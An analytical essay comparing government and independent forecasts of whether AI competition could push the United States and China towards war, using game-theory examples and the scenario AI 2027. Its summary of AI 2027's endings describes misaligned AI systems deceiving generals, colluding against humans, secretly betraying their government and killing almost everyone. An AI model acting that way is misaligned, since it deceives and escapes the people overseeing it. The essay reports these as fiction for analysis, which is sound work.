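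| Military AI | China's armed forces probably plan to use language models for deception, fake news and attack networks | AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts and could make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous |
| Pressure on Taiwan in the coming year | Likely to become stronger | China will probably keep trying to set the conditions for unification "short of conflict" |
| Invasion of Taiwan | China threatens force if necessary | China still threatens force, but its leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline |
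| Effect of a Taiwan conflict on chip supplies | It "would" disrupt American access | It "may" disrupt American access |

The 2026 assessment's wording on Taiwan is milder, but the reason is unclear. Tulsi Gabbard said in her prepared remarks to senators that the new edition follows the priorities of President Trump's National Security Strategy, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026). Trump and Xi had reached an agreement in Busan in October 2025, and the agencies thought Beijing wanted a stable economic relationship. The milder wording could therefore reflect new intelligence, a calmer year or a change in what the administration wanted to emphasise.

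The judgement about 2027 attracted the most attention. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), it contradicts the widespread view that earlier official remarks were evidence of a deadline. The Taipei Times (2026) contrasted it with the Pentagon's view, a few months earlier, that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. The two judgements are compatible, because a country can prepare for a war it doesn't plan to start. The agencies also report that Chinese officials know an invasion by sea would carry a high risk of failure. They don't discuss whether better software might someday lead those officials to believe the risk is no longer high, which is the important question for anyone worried about AI.

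#### An AI race without a war

The agencies describe an AI race fairly directly, writing that American leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" and is driving other powers to build competing industries. They don't say that a country might attack because it is losing the race. The AI section covers targeting, cyber operations and autonomous vehicles but doesn't mention escalation.

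They do reason this way about other technologies. In the 2026 edition, they judge that Chinese officials probably fear Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, because it could make Washington more willing to start military action in a crisis. They also expect tougher American satellites to create a security dilemma, in which rivals respond with new weapons and more aggressive strategies.

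The strait example shows why the same reasoning could apply to AI. Software that finds hidden launchers cut Norland's loss from striking first from 40 to 10. A shield that stopped three-quarters of the missiles Sudland fired back would have the same effect, so Sudland has as much reason to fear the software as the shield. The agencies may have left AI out because nobody has yet shown that it can find enough launchers, whereas Golden Dome is a public programme and China has already reacted to it.

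The assessment links AI and war more clearly when it covers the chip supply, though mostly in terms of how war could affect AI. The agencies warn that a conflict over Taiwan may disrupt American access to chips, much as a conflict restricts the chip supply in the British government's Open Frontier scenario.

#### Cyberattacks and accidents

The 2025 edition contains the agencies' most useful account of escalation. If Beijing believed that a major conflict with the United States was imminent, it might attack American infrastructure and military systems to deter American military action by slowing decisions in Washington, spreading panic and delaying the movement of troops. But Washington could easily take such an attack for the start of the war, so Beijing might cause a conflict by wrongly believing that one was imminent.

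In 2026 the agencies expected Chinese cyberattacks to cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport if the United States fought for Taiwan. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) criticises them for understating the cyber threat and China's strategy towards Taiwan. Gabbard told senators that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats, since attackers and defenders both use it to work faster. She cited an August 2025 data-extortion operation against governments, hospitals and emergency services. Defense One reported that China ran the operation, but her prepared remarks mention only "cyber actors".

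The agencies also warn of inadvertent escalation around the Senkaku islands, which Japan administers and China claims. In 2025 they noted that tension there had last flared up a decade earlier. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, described a possible invasion of Taiwan as a threat to Japan's survival, and the agencies now expect more Chinese patrols and a greater risk of accidents. The collision in "Orbits" happens near these islands, but the escalation the agencies warn of does not depend on AI.

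The same is true of the danger that Gabbard considered Russia's most serious threat to the United States, which is that a conflict in Ukraine or elsewhere escalates into direct fighting and the use of nuclear weapons. The assessment's discussion of the war in Ukraine covers AI and autonomy elsewhere. Remotely operated and autonomous weapons have forced both sides to find new tactics within weeks, which makes it harder for either to know what the other can do.

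### British and NATO planning

Defence planners look further ahead than the intelligence agencies because ships and aircraft take decades to build and use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) looks out to 2055 and describes five scenarios for the world order. It does not represent official policy. The UK Defence Journal's *UK explores possible future where Russia wins China leads* (2024) reports that in one scenario, Russia wins its war in Ukraine and China leads the world.

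Six months before publishing it, the ministry had joined the foreign ministry in commissioning a short study of military AI from RAND Europe. The study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, concluded that AI could affect the balance between attack and defence, the path from a crisis to war, and the stability of nuclear deterrence, and that these effects are connected.

Suppose AI makes it much easier for Norland to break into the computers that control Sudland's missiles. To make sure it can still retaliate, Sudland allows more of its officers to launch without orders from the capital. This preserves deterrence, since Norland can no longer prevent retaliation by disabling one headquarters. But it also makes false alarms more dangerous, because a frightened officer can now start a nuclear war.

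NATO's planners also treat AI as one influence among many. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis* (2024), which looks ahead to 2043, lists disruptive technologies, including AI, among seven drivers of change. The others include climate breakdown, scarce resources and competition over areas that no country owns.

More specific work on escalation followed in March 2026 with *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), which examined how adversaries might counter the alliance's AI. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, conducted the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Kunertova argues that using AI in an attack does not by itself make nuclear war more or less likely, because governments will respond to what the attack does, whether or not AI was involved. AI still makes mistakes more likely because it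 is fast, hard to understand and dependent on physical equipment that an enemy can attack.

The first part of this argument is probably right about large attacks but is less convincing about small incidents. If a Norland drone sinks a Sudland frigate and kills 200 sailors, Sudland's government is unlikely to care much whether a person or a program chose the target. When nobody dies, Sudland has to decide what Norland meant, and an attack that a program chose may look like a malfunction. Norland could apologise and blame its software, which might calm the crisis the first time, but by the third time Sudland might suspect that this was an excuse.

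Kunertova's view also differs from that of the Ottawa workshop, but only partly, because they address different situations. Kunertova writes about AI as part of the equipment of existing armed forces. The workshop's participants feared that a country would be attacked for possessing a superintelligence, even if it had not yet used it against anyone.

### Intelligentized warfare and a student forecast

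China's armed forces call war with AI "intelligentized warfare". *Techno Warfare 2035* (Carlson, Arvelo and colleagues, 2023), a study by five American officers at the US Army War College, traces the idea to China's defence white paper of July 2019. It describes intelligentized warfare as combining AI with cloud computing, large data sets, quantum information and unmanned systems to dominate an opponent without conventional war. This includes influencing or controlling what people on the other side think and decide, an area strategists call the cognitive domain.

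This is an American summary, and Chinese officers might emphasise other things. It fits the US intelligence agencies' judgement in 2025 that China's armed forces probably planned to use language models to spread fake news and imitate people. If the summary is accurate, the concept appeals to a government that wants to win without much fighting, but it could easily go wrong. Norland might corrupt the information on Sudland's screens, hoping that Sudland's commanders will give up. They may instead conclude that a missile attack is coming, as Norland's commanders did in the original example when they lost their satellite.

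Like NSCAI, Carlson and colleagues think competition could remove people from some military decisions. They cite General Murray, a former head of Army Futures Command, who said the Pentagon might have to relax its rules so that American forces could defeat drone swarms. They also think machines make it easier to start a conflict, since a government risks fewer of its own soldiers and can more plausibly deny responsibility.

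Unlike the British and Canadian scenarios, the study gives odds. Carlson and colleagues consider it "highly likely", which they define as 71 to 85 percent, that intelligentized warfare will evolve by 2035 into "techno-sentient warfare", in which AI systems cooperate, adapt and make complex decisions with little human input. The officers don't claim that the systems will be conscious.

The officers attach the same 71 to 85 percent to every judgement they call highly likely, including that gene editing and other technology will revolutionise what small special-operations units can do by 2035. The range is therefore the phrase put into numbers, not the result of a calculation. The main forecast would also be hard to score, because in 2035 two people could look at the same army and disagree about whether "techno-sentient" best describes how it fights.

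A more serious problem is that a forecast about long wars can be read in two ways. Carlson and colleagues write that wars of attrition, in which each side tries to exhaust the other, are "almost certain" (86 to 99 percent) for countries that fight in this new way in 2035. Taken literally, this means that such wars are almost sure to happen. But their explanation suggests they mean that if two such countries fight, neither will easily win quickly. The National Intelligence Council also doubted that future wars would be more decisive. On the second reading, the officers give a view of how long a war between the United States and China might last, but no probability that it will happen.

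The study is weak evidence of what the US Army expects. The officers wrote it between October 2022 and May 2023 as part of a master's degree, in answer to a question from an intelligence official at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. They state that it doesn't necessarily reflect official policy, and they report only moderate confidence because the questions were complex and they had little time.

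## What nongovernmental forecasts say leads from AI to war

The Army War College officers estimated how armies will fight in 2035 but not how likely a war is. Writers outside government have been more willing to give dates and name countries, though they disagree about whether AI will lead to war at all. The most detailed account, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), describes month by month how a race to build superhuman AI brings the United States and China close to war.

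Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. To write *AI 2027*, their team, now called the AI Futures Project, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They call it a scenario, but their stated goal is "predictive accuracy", so it is closer to a forecast than the British or Canadian scenarios. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but a vague story gives other people nothing specific to disagree with.

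### From a theft to a plan for air strikes

The story has two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

1. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is roughly six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader starts to nationalise AI research and to concentrate it at a nuclear power plant. Some party members talk about blockading or invading Taiwan to end the West's advantage in chips.
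2. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. Thousands of copies of this system can search for weaknesses in computer networks at the same time.
3. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage, because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.
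4. By August AI systems dominate AI research. China has 10 percent of the computing power and American companies have 70 percent. Washington tightens its export controls, which makes it harder for China to catch up.
5. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead would be enough to disable a rival's defences. As a last resort, they ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China also proposes arms control, and the Americans aren't interested.

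The theft starts the confrontation, and the gap in computing power keeps it going. In August 2027, American AI systems make research on algorithms 25 times as fast as it would be without AI, while Chinese systems make it 10 times as fast. DeepCent is only two months behind, but each month the gap grows by an amount of progress that would take 15 months without AI.

This explanation is a useful addition to the British Take-Off scenario, in which states fear a small lead but the Government Office for Science doesn't explain in much detail how it would grow. The explanation covers only a lead in research, though. Somebody still has to turn the research into weapons, and in the story the Pentagon's bureaucracy slows this in 2026. Cyberattacks are the exception because a new system could start on them almost at once, so the fear makes most sense if cyberattacks alone could cripple a country.

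### Two endings without a war

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in autumn 2027 that their latest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario has a different ending for each decision.

In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. China is three months behind and offers large concessions for a pause, but the Americans refuse because they are winning. In 2028 Agent-4's successor convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese system makes the same argument about America in Beijing. The American generals agree to take humans out of the loop, and both countries build huge arsenals of drones and missiles. The two systems have meanwhile agreed to help each other against the humans. In 2029 they arrange a peace treaty that replaces both with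 a joint successor, which is also misaligned and kills almost everyone in 2030.

War comes closer in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and loses its lead. The US government then gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, leaving it with five times as much as DeepCent. The Chinese fear they will never catch up and consider going to war unless both sides slow down. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but agree on none of them. In February 2028, OpenBrain's new system warns the president that attempting outright victory might provoke a nuclear war. The president tries anyway, thinking there would probably be time for a deal before a war went nuclear. The AI systems on both sides negotiate a July treaty that averts war, and the Chinese system secretly betrays its government.

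China's behaviour differs oddly between the endings. It considers war when the two companies' systems are about equally good, but in the race ending, when it is three months behind and knows that American AI could soon overthrow its government, it only asks for a treaty. Expecting to fall behind may be more frightening than being behind, which would fit the idea of preventive war. But in the race ending China is behind and also expects to fall further behind, and the scenario doesn't really explain why it doesn't consider war.

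Both endings also rely on AI systems to stop the arms race, so they offer little help to a government that wants to stop it earlier. The team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies on people instead. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except their models' weights.

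The slowdown ending contains a good argument for slowing down instead of stopping. Suppose each country secretly keeps 5 percent of its computing power. If all the known data centres shut down, the hidden ones do the fastest AI research in the world, and the country that cheats better eventually wins. If the known data centres instead keep working at half speed under inspection, they remain ten times as fast as the hidden ones, so cheating gains little. This partly answers NSCAI's objection that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a few lines of code in a drone. Inspectors would still need to check what the chips were doing, which the authors think would require tamper-resistant devices that both countries helped to design.

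### How the dates moved

*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. They never said they were confident in that year. Kokotajlo's median forecast, the date by which he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving, was 2028 at publication and had moved to December 2030 by January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

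The dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), and all of them thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed down. In the original story, it arrives in August 2027.

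These are forecasts about technology, and the authors gave no similar odds for a theft, a strike on a data centre or a war. The November update does address theft, the first step towards war. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the weights. However, the AI Futures Project saw no sign in August 2026 that China had merged its AI companies' projects. In the story, that merger creates the secure site that withstands the American cyberattacks. Without it, the attacks might succeed, and China would have to decide how to respond.

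### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that rivals would sabotage a country that tried to use AI to dominate them. They hope the threat of such sabotage would prevent a war. Four years earlier, NSCAI, which Schmidt chaired, had wanted the United States to win the AI competition. These positions are compatible if the United States can lead without appearing to seek a monopoly, but a nervous rival may not see the difference.

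Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. When rivals discover that a country is pursuing a project that could give it a decisive advantage, they threaten to wreck the project, for instance with cyberattacks. The country expects them to succeed, so it abandons the project or never begins. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a description of what may soon happen between major powers, and deny that they are advocating attacks. They contrast it with earlier calls for one country to seize a monopoly through superintelligence. They think the arrangement can discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation if governments maintain it carefully.

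The comparison with nuclear weapons is helpful but has a weakness. Suppose a successful project would be worth 100 to Norland, and sabotage would cost it 25 in ruined equipment and lost time. If *s* is the probability that sabotage succeeds, Norland expects to gain from the project as long as

100(1 − *s*) > 25*s*,

which is true whenever *s* is below 0.8. Sudland's threat therefore has to work more than 80 percent of the time. If the penalty were a nuclear attack that cost Norland 9,900, a 1 percent chance would be enough to deter it. Nuclear deterrence can tolerate a lot of doubt because the punishment is so terrible, but deterrence by sabotage needs sabotage that nearly always works.

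In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks fail to stop China's AI development. The attacks of February 2027 fail because China has isolated its computers, and they leave both countries more hostile. A year later, in the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks reduce China's rate of progress by 40 percent, which is serious but not enough to make China give up. The scenario is fictional, but the obstacle is realistic, since a country that expects sabotage has good reason to protect its data centres.

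Sudland could make its threat more convincing by adding missile strikes. Strikes would make the project easier to stop, but they would kill people and might look like the start of a larger attack. Sudland could also be wrong about what the building was for. The Ottawa workshop's organisers seem to have had this problem in mind when they suggested that rivals agree in advance on predictable forms of sabotage and retaliation. Such an agreement would help more with misunderstandings than with a government that understood the threat and decided the project was worth the risk.

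### What 450 experts expect

Most geopolitical experts expect a more traditional war. In autumn 2025 the Atlantic Council asked nearly 450 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries about the next ten years, and summarised their answers in *Welcome to 2036* (2026). According to Semafor, 70 percent predicted a conflict over Taiwan, up from 65 percent a year earlier.

Forty percent of respondents expected another world war. Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* (2025) reports the same share for the previous survey, which defined a world war as a conflict among great powers on several fronts. So worry about Taiwan increased while the expectation of a world war did not, perhaps because some respondents think a war over Taiwan could remain limited.

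These figures are shares of respondents, so 40 percent expecting a world war does not mean a 40 percent chance of one. In the earlier survey, for example, the 65 percent for Taiwan included everyone who "somewhat or strongly" agreed. If 40 respondents in 100 think the chance of a world war is 60 percent and the other 60 think it is 10 percent, the average estimate is 30 percent. If the first group thinks it is 90 percent and the second thinks it is 45 percent, the average is 63 percent, although the same number of people expect a war.

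IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* reports that 58 percent of respondents expected artificial general intelligence by 2036 and 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect, although the share expecting a negative effect had risen by three percentage points. Respondents also expected armies to use AI to kill people without a human in the loop.

These percentages don't show whether the experts think AI will cause the war. Since 58 and 40 add up to 98, possibly nobody in the survey expects both artificial general intelligence and a world war. Many of them probably do, but someone could easily expect a war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. The respondents are also likely to know more about Taiwan than about machine learning, so their answers on conflict deserve more weight than their predicted date for artificial general intelligence. They answered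 before Trump and Xi reached agreements on AI and crisis communication in late 2026.

### If institutions set the pace

On the day Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast back to 2027, another group announced a research organisation founded on the view that society will change more slowly than the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations limit how fast it affects the world. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics for assuming that superintelligence would remove those limits.

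Two of the three had made a similar case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet. The newer essay gives the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to make drug testing faster too, so they regard the delay as a problem to work on.

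Their main theses don't mention war, but they fairly clearly imply that a two-month lead in research would hardly justify one. Suppose Norland's AI designs a much better missile in a week. Norland's navy still has to test it, buy it, fit it to ships and train crews, which might take four years. Sudland would see some of this happening and could copy the missile, build defences or negotiate.

This reassurance is weaker for cyberattacks, because a government can copy software in minutes and use it without building anything. Armies can also change quickly when they have to. Both sides in Ukraine have found new tactics within weeks. And leaders might not believe in the delay. If Sudland's government thinks Norland will be able to disarm it next month, Sudland may attack even though Norland's navy has not yet bought the equipment it would need.

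The two groups also disagree about AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is sensible because such results can go out of date within months. If the gap closes in 2027, *AI 2027* could be right about the pace of progress in laboratories, and Kapoor and colleagues could still be right that armies will be slow to adopt AI.

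They think resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. It could also reduce the danger of war. If Sudland can restore its power grid in an hour, Norland gains less by attacking it, and Sudland has less reason to panic during a blackout. The British Slow Burn scenario, in which strong cyber defences prevent serious escalation, is the closest official counterpart.

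### The accounts side by side

The table includes the official accounts that say most about escalation.

| Account | Time horizon | Trigger | What drives escalation | What stops it | Does AI act on its own goals? | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Intelligence Council, "Orbits" | To 2032 | A water dispute and explosions in New Delhi | Cyberattacks, and AI advisers that misread signals | American and Chinese mediation | No | None |
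| NSCAI | About a decade from 2021 | No particular incident | Untested weapons, misread signals and speed | Human control of nuclear weapons, talks and tripwires | No | None |
| Government Office for Science, Take-Off | 2030 | No particular incident | Fear of a small lead, doubt about who is attacking, and speed | Nothing described | Yes | None |
| Ottawa workshop | 2030 | One country's sole control of superintelligence | Fear of domination, and misjudging who is ahead | Proposed arms control and predictable sabotage | In one scenario | None |
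| US threat assessment, 2026 | Mostly the coming year | Taiwan, or an accident near the Senkaku islands | Miscalculation | For Taiwan, the high risk that an invasion would fail | Raised as a concern | In words such as "probably" |
| *AI 2027* | To 2030, with a glimpse of 2035 | Theft of an AI model | A growing gap in computing power, then AI advisers | A treaty that AI systems negotiate | Yes | For AI milestones, not for war |
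| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Soon, with no fixed date | A bid for dominance through AI | Sabotage, if the threat of it fails | The threat of sabotage | The argument doesn't depend on it | None |
| Atlantic Council survey | To 2036 | Taiwan | Not explained by the figures | Not explained by the figures | Not explained by the figures | Shares of experts, not probabilities |
| Kapoor and colleagues | No fixed date | None described | None described | By implication, slow institutions and resilience | Alignment is one of several defences | None |

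*AI 2027*, an American story, and Take-Off, by British civil servants, agree more closely than any other two accounts, but they probably aren't independent. In *AI 2027*, officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and Take-Off used the same phrase fourteen months later. Both compare the mood to the Cold War and include a leaked memo about a misaligned system, and in both the United States eventually gives close allies limited access to its best AI. The British team had most likely read *AI 2027*, so a minister who finds the same warning in both should not count it twice.

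## Whether a lead in AI gives a rival reason to strike first

In both *AI 2027* and the British Take-Off scenario, governments fear that a small lead in AI could leave a rival defenceless, but no country in either story starts a war over it. Four things have to happen before such a lead causes a war.

1. The lead turns into a decisive advantage, large enough to disarm a rival.
2. The rival sees this coming.
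3. The rival can still do something effective about it.
4. The rival expects to do better by acting than by waiting.

As in Take-Off, a mistaken belief in the lead can be enough.

| Account | Can a lead disarm a rival? | Would the rival see it coming? | Could the rival act in time? | Would acting beat waiting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Intelligence Council | Doubtful | No view | No view | Only in a crisis, to avoid losing missiles to a surprise attack |
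| NSCAI | A lead grows, but not necessarily that far | Rivals might fear a surprise attack | No view | No view |
| Government Office for Science, Take-Off | States fear so | Yes | No view | States take greater risks, but none attacks |
| Ottawa workshop | Yes, if one country alone has superintelligence | Yes, though perhaps wrongly | Possibly | Possibly, even at the risk of nuclear war |
| US threat assessment, 2026 | Mentions only a "first-mover advantage" | No view | No view | No view |
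| *AI 2027* | American officials think it possible | Yes, through spies | Only partly | China considers war |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Yes | Yes | Yes, through sabotage | Yes, for sabotage |
| Kapoor and colleagues | By implication, not quickly | By implication, yes | By implication, yes | By implication, no |

The government agencies mostly stop at fear. Only the Ottawa workshop and the nongovernmental authors go on to an attack.

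### Why a government might prefer to fight now

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so two well-informed governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer. One reason they sometimes fail, according to Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist explanations for war*, is that governments keep secrets and have an incentive to lie about their strength. Another is that a government may be unable to promise convincingly that it will keep a deal after becoming stronger. Fearon traces preventive war to the latter problem.

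Suppose Norland and Sudland share an income of 100 a year from the strait for six years. If they fight this year, each has an even chance of winning. The winner takes all the income, and the war costs each side 15. War now is worth 0.5 × 600 − 15 = 285 to either country. But Norland is building an AI system that will improve its chance of winning a war starting next year. By then, five years of income, or 500, will be left.

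| | Norland's chance rises to 85 percent | Norland's chance rises to 60 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What war next year is worth to Norland | 0.85 × 500 − 15 = 410 | 0.60 × 500 − 15 = 285 |
| The most Sudland can keep over the last five years | 500 − 410 = 90 | 500 − 285 = 215 |
| The most Sudland can get by waiting | 100 + 90 = 190 | 100 + 215 = 315 |
| What war now is worth to Sudland | 285 | 285 |
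| Sudland's better choice | Fight | Wait, if Norland offers enough |

These sums assume that Norland offers Sudland generous terms. Norland gives up the whole 100 this year, and later takes only what it could expect from fighting, leaving Sudland the rest. Even so, Sudland fights if Norland's chance will rise above 66 percent. In Fearon's model, which has no final year, the rising state keeps everything beyond what its rival could get by fighting. Sudland would then get only 160 by waiting in the 85 percent case, so it would still fight. In the 60 percent case it would get 285, and wouldn't care either way.

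The war in the 85 percent case is wasteful, because a better deal exists. Norland could give Sudland 100 this year and 37 in each later year, a total of 285. Norland would keep 315, more than it could expect from a war now. But next year Norland could expect 410 from a war, so it would have no reason to settle for 315. Sudland knows this and doesn't believe Norland's promise of later payments, so the deal fails even though neither government is greedy or misinformed.

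According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. Fearon also quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor is right, the motive is common enough to take seriously, although no great power had nuclear weapons then.

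Preventive war differs from the crisis in the strait, where Norland worried that Sudland might attack within hours, but Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is usually enough to start a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought this advantage was large, but they had stayed at peace for years while holding the same weapons. This suggests that an AI lead is most dangerous while it is growing quickly.

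The example leaves out nuclear weapons, which change the result. If each side lost 250 in a war instead of 15, war now would be worth only 50 to Sudland, so it would do better to take the 100 this year, even if it expected nothing afterwards. Sudland might still fight if it considered losing its independence much worse than getting nothing. This is why the Ottawa workshop's participants worried about superintelligence rather than ordinary military software.

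### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned. He argues that AI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. This would take thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse as a whole.

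For example, suppose Sudland has 100 mobile launchers and Norland has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, Norland has a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of destroying them all. On average, one launcher survives, and it could destroy a city. Norland would need a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each launcher to have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all. A missile shield could help by intercepting missiles from the surviving launchers. A cyberattack might disable every launcher at once, but if it failed, it might leave all 100 working.

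Sudland would also respond. Fearon's examples include decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably and control systems with no connection to outside networks. The National Intelligence Council thought submarines might become easier to find by 2040. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, a government could keep them in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships and submarines couldn't follow. A country that feared missile defences could smuggle weapons into its rival's territory before a war. These measures should preserve deterrence, but some are alarming, and Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would have its own dangers.

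This is a strong argument against a sudden conquest of China, Russia or the United States. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons make even North Korea, which is small and poor, quite secure against invasion. The argument applies less to conflicts over territory outside a nuclear power's borders. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI lead could therefore matter a great deal around Taiwan, where many experts expect a war, without threatening anyone's nuclear forces.

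Others are less sure that deterrence would survive superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's 1995 theory to AI, estimates a more than 50 percent chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. It lists new weapons, rapid economic growth and attacks on a rival's ability to retaliate as possible sources of that advantage. Fearon objects that if one can imagine any ability for such a system, no defence will ever seem good enough. His objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that such abilities are impossible.

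Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but they think a rival might attack because it believes one is possible. A RAND exercise using fictional news of a breakthrough offers some support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought artificial general intelligence would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures exist partly to catch mistaken beliefs.

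### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A lead in AI can produce discoveries with obvious intelligence value. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security relies on. Correcting a programming error won't remove such weaknesses. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also don't affect the American government's "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

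The official warnings were harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. A foreign intelligence service reading the same notices would have had reason to wonder what the United States could already decrypt.

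The discoveries support part of the argument for a first strike. An American lead in AI quickly produced knowledge that other governments would want, and American officials had it before the public did. If the crews of Sudland's mobile launchers reported their positions over a link with such a weakness, Norland might learn where the launchers were. Norland might also be able to forge orders, which could be even more useful to it than stealing messages.

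But this is still far from the ability to disarm anyone. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any military system uses them. Fearon expected governments to protect nuclear communications by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. A mathematical weakness could defeat the encryption but not the tables, as long as nobody stole or reused them.

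The affected countries could also switch to encryption that doesn't have the weakness, which would cost much less than war. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027 and won't publish their methods. Governments with older equipment may take longer, and messages that a rival has already recorded may remain readable. Still, Sudland would have little reason to bomb Norland's data centres over a problem that new software could mostly solve.

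The advantage may not last long either. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American labs "are not the only research labs", so a Chinese lab may find the same weaknesses or have found them already. The warning also gave every government a reason to look for them.

### The computing gap

A lead is more frightening to a rival that has no prospect of catching up, and China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia that the Chinese company Huawei equips with its own chips. The centre has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects this to rise to the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028.

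The American lead is clearest in chip production. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the gap in memory to shrink to 11 times and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would put Nvidia's total output at about 100 times Huawei's.

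A Chinese official could use these numbers to argue for either war or patience, because the case for preventive war depends on how the gap is expected to change rather than on its size in 2026. An official who compares the two companies' output would expect China's relative position to improve by 2028, which is a reason to wait. One who believes that AI will soon speed up AI research might think waiting until 2028 would be too late.

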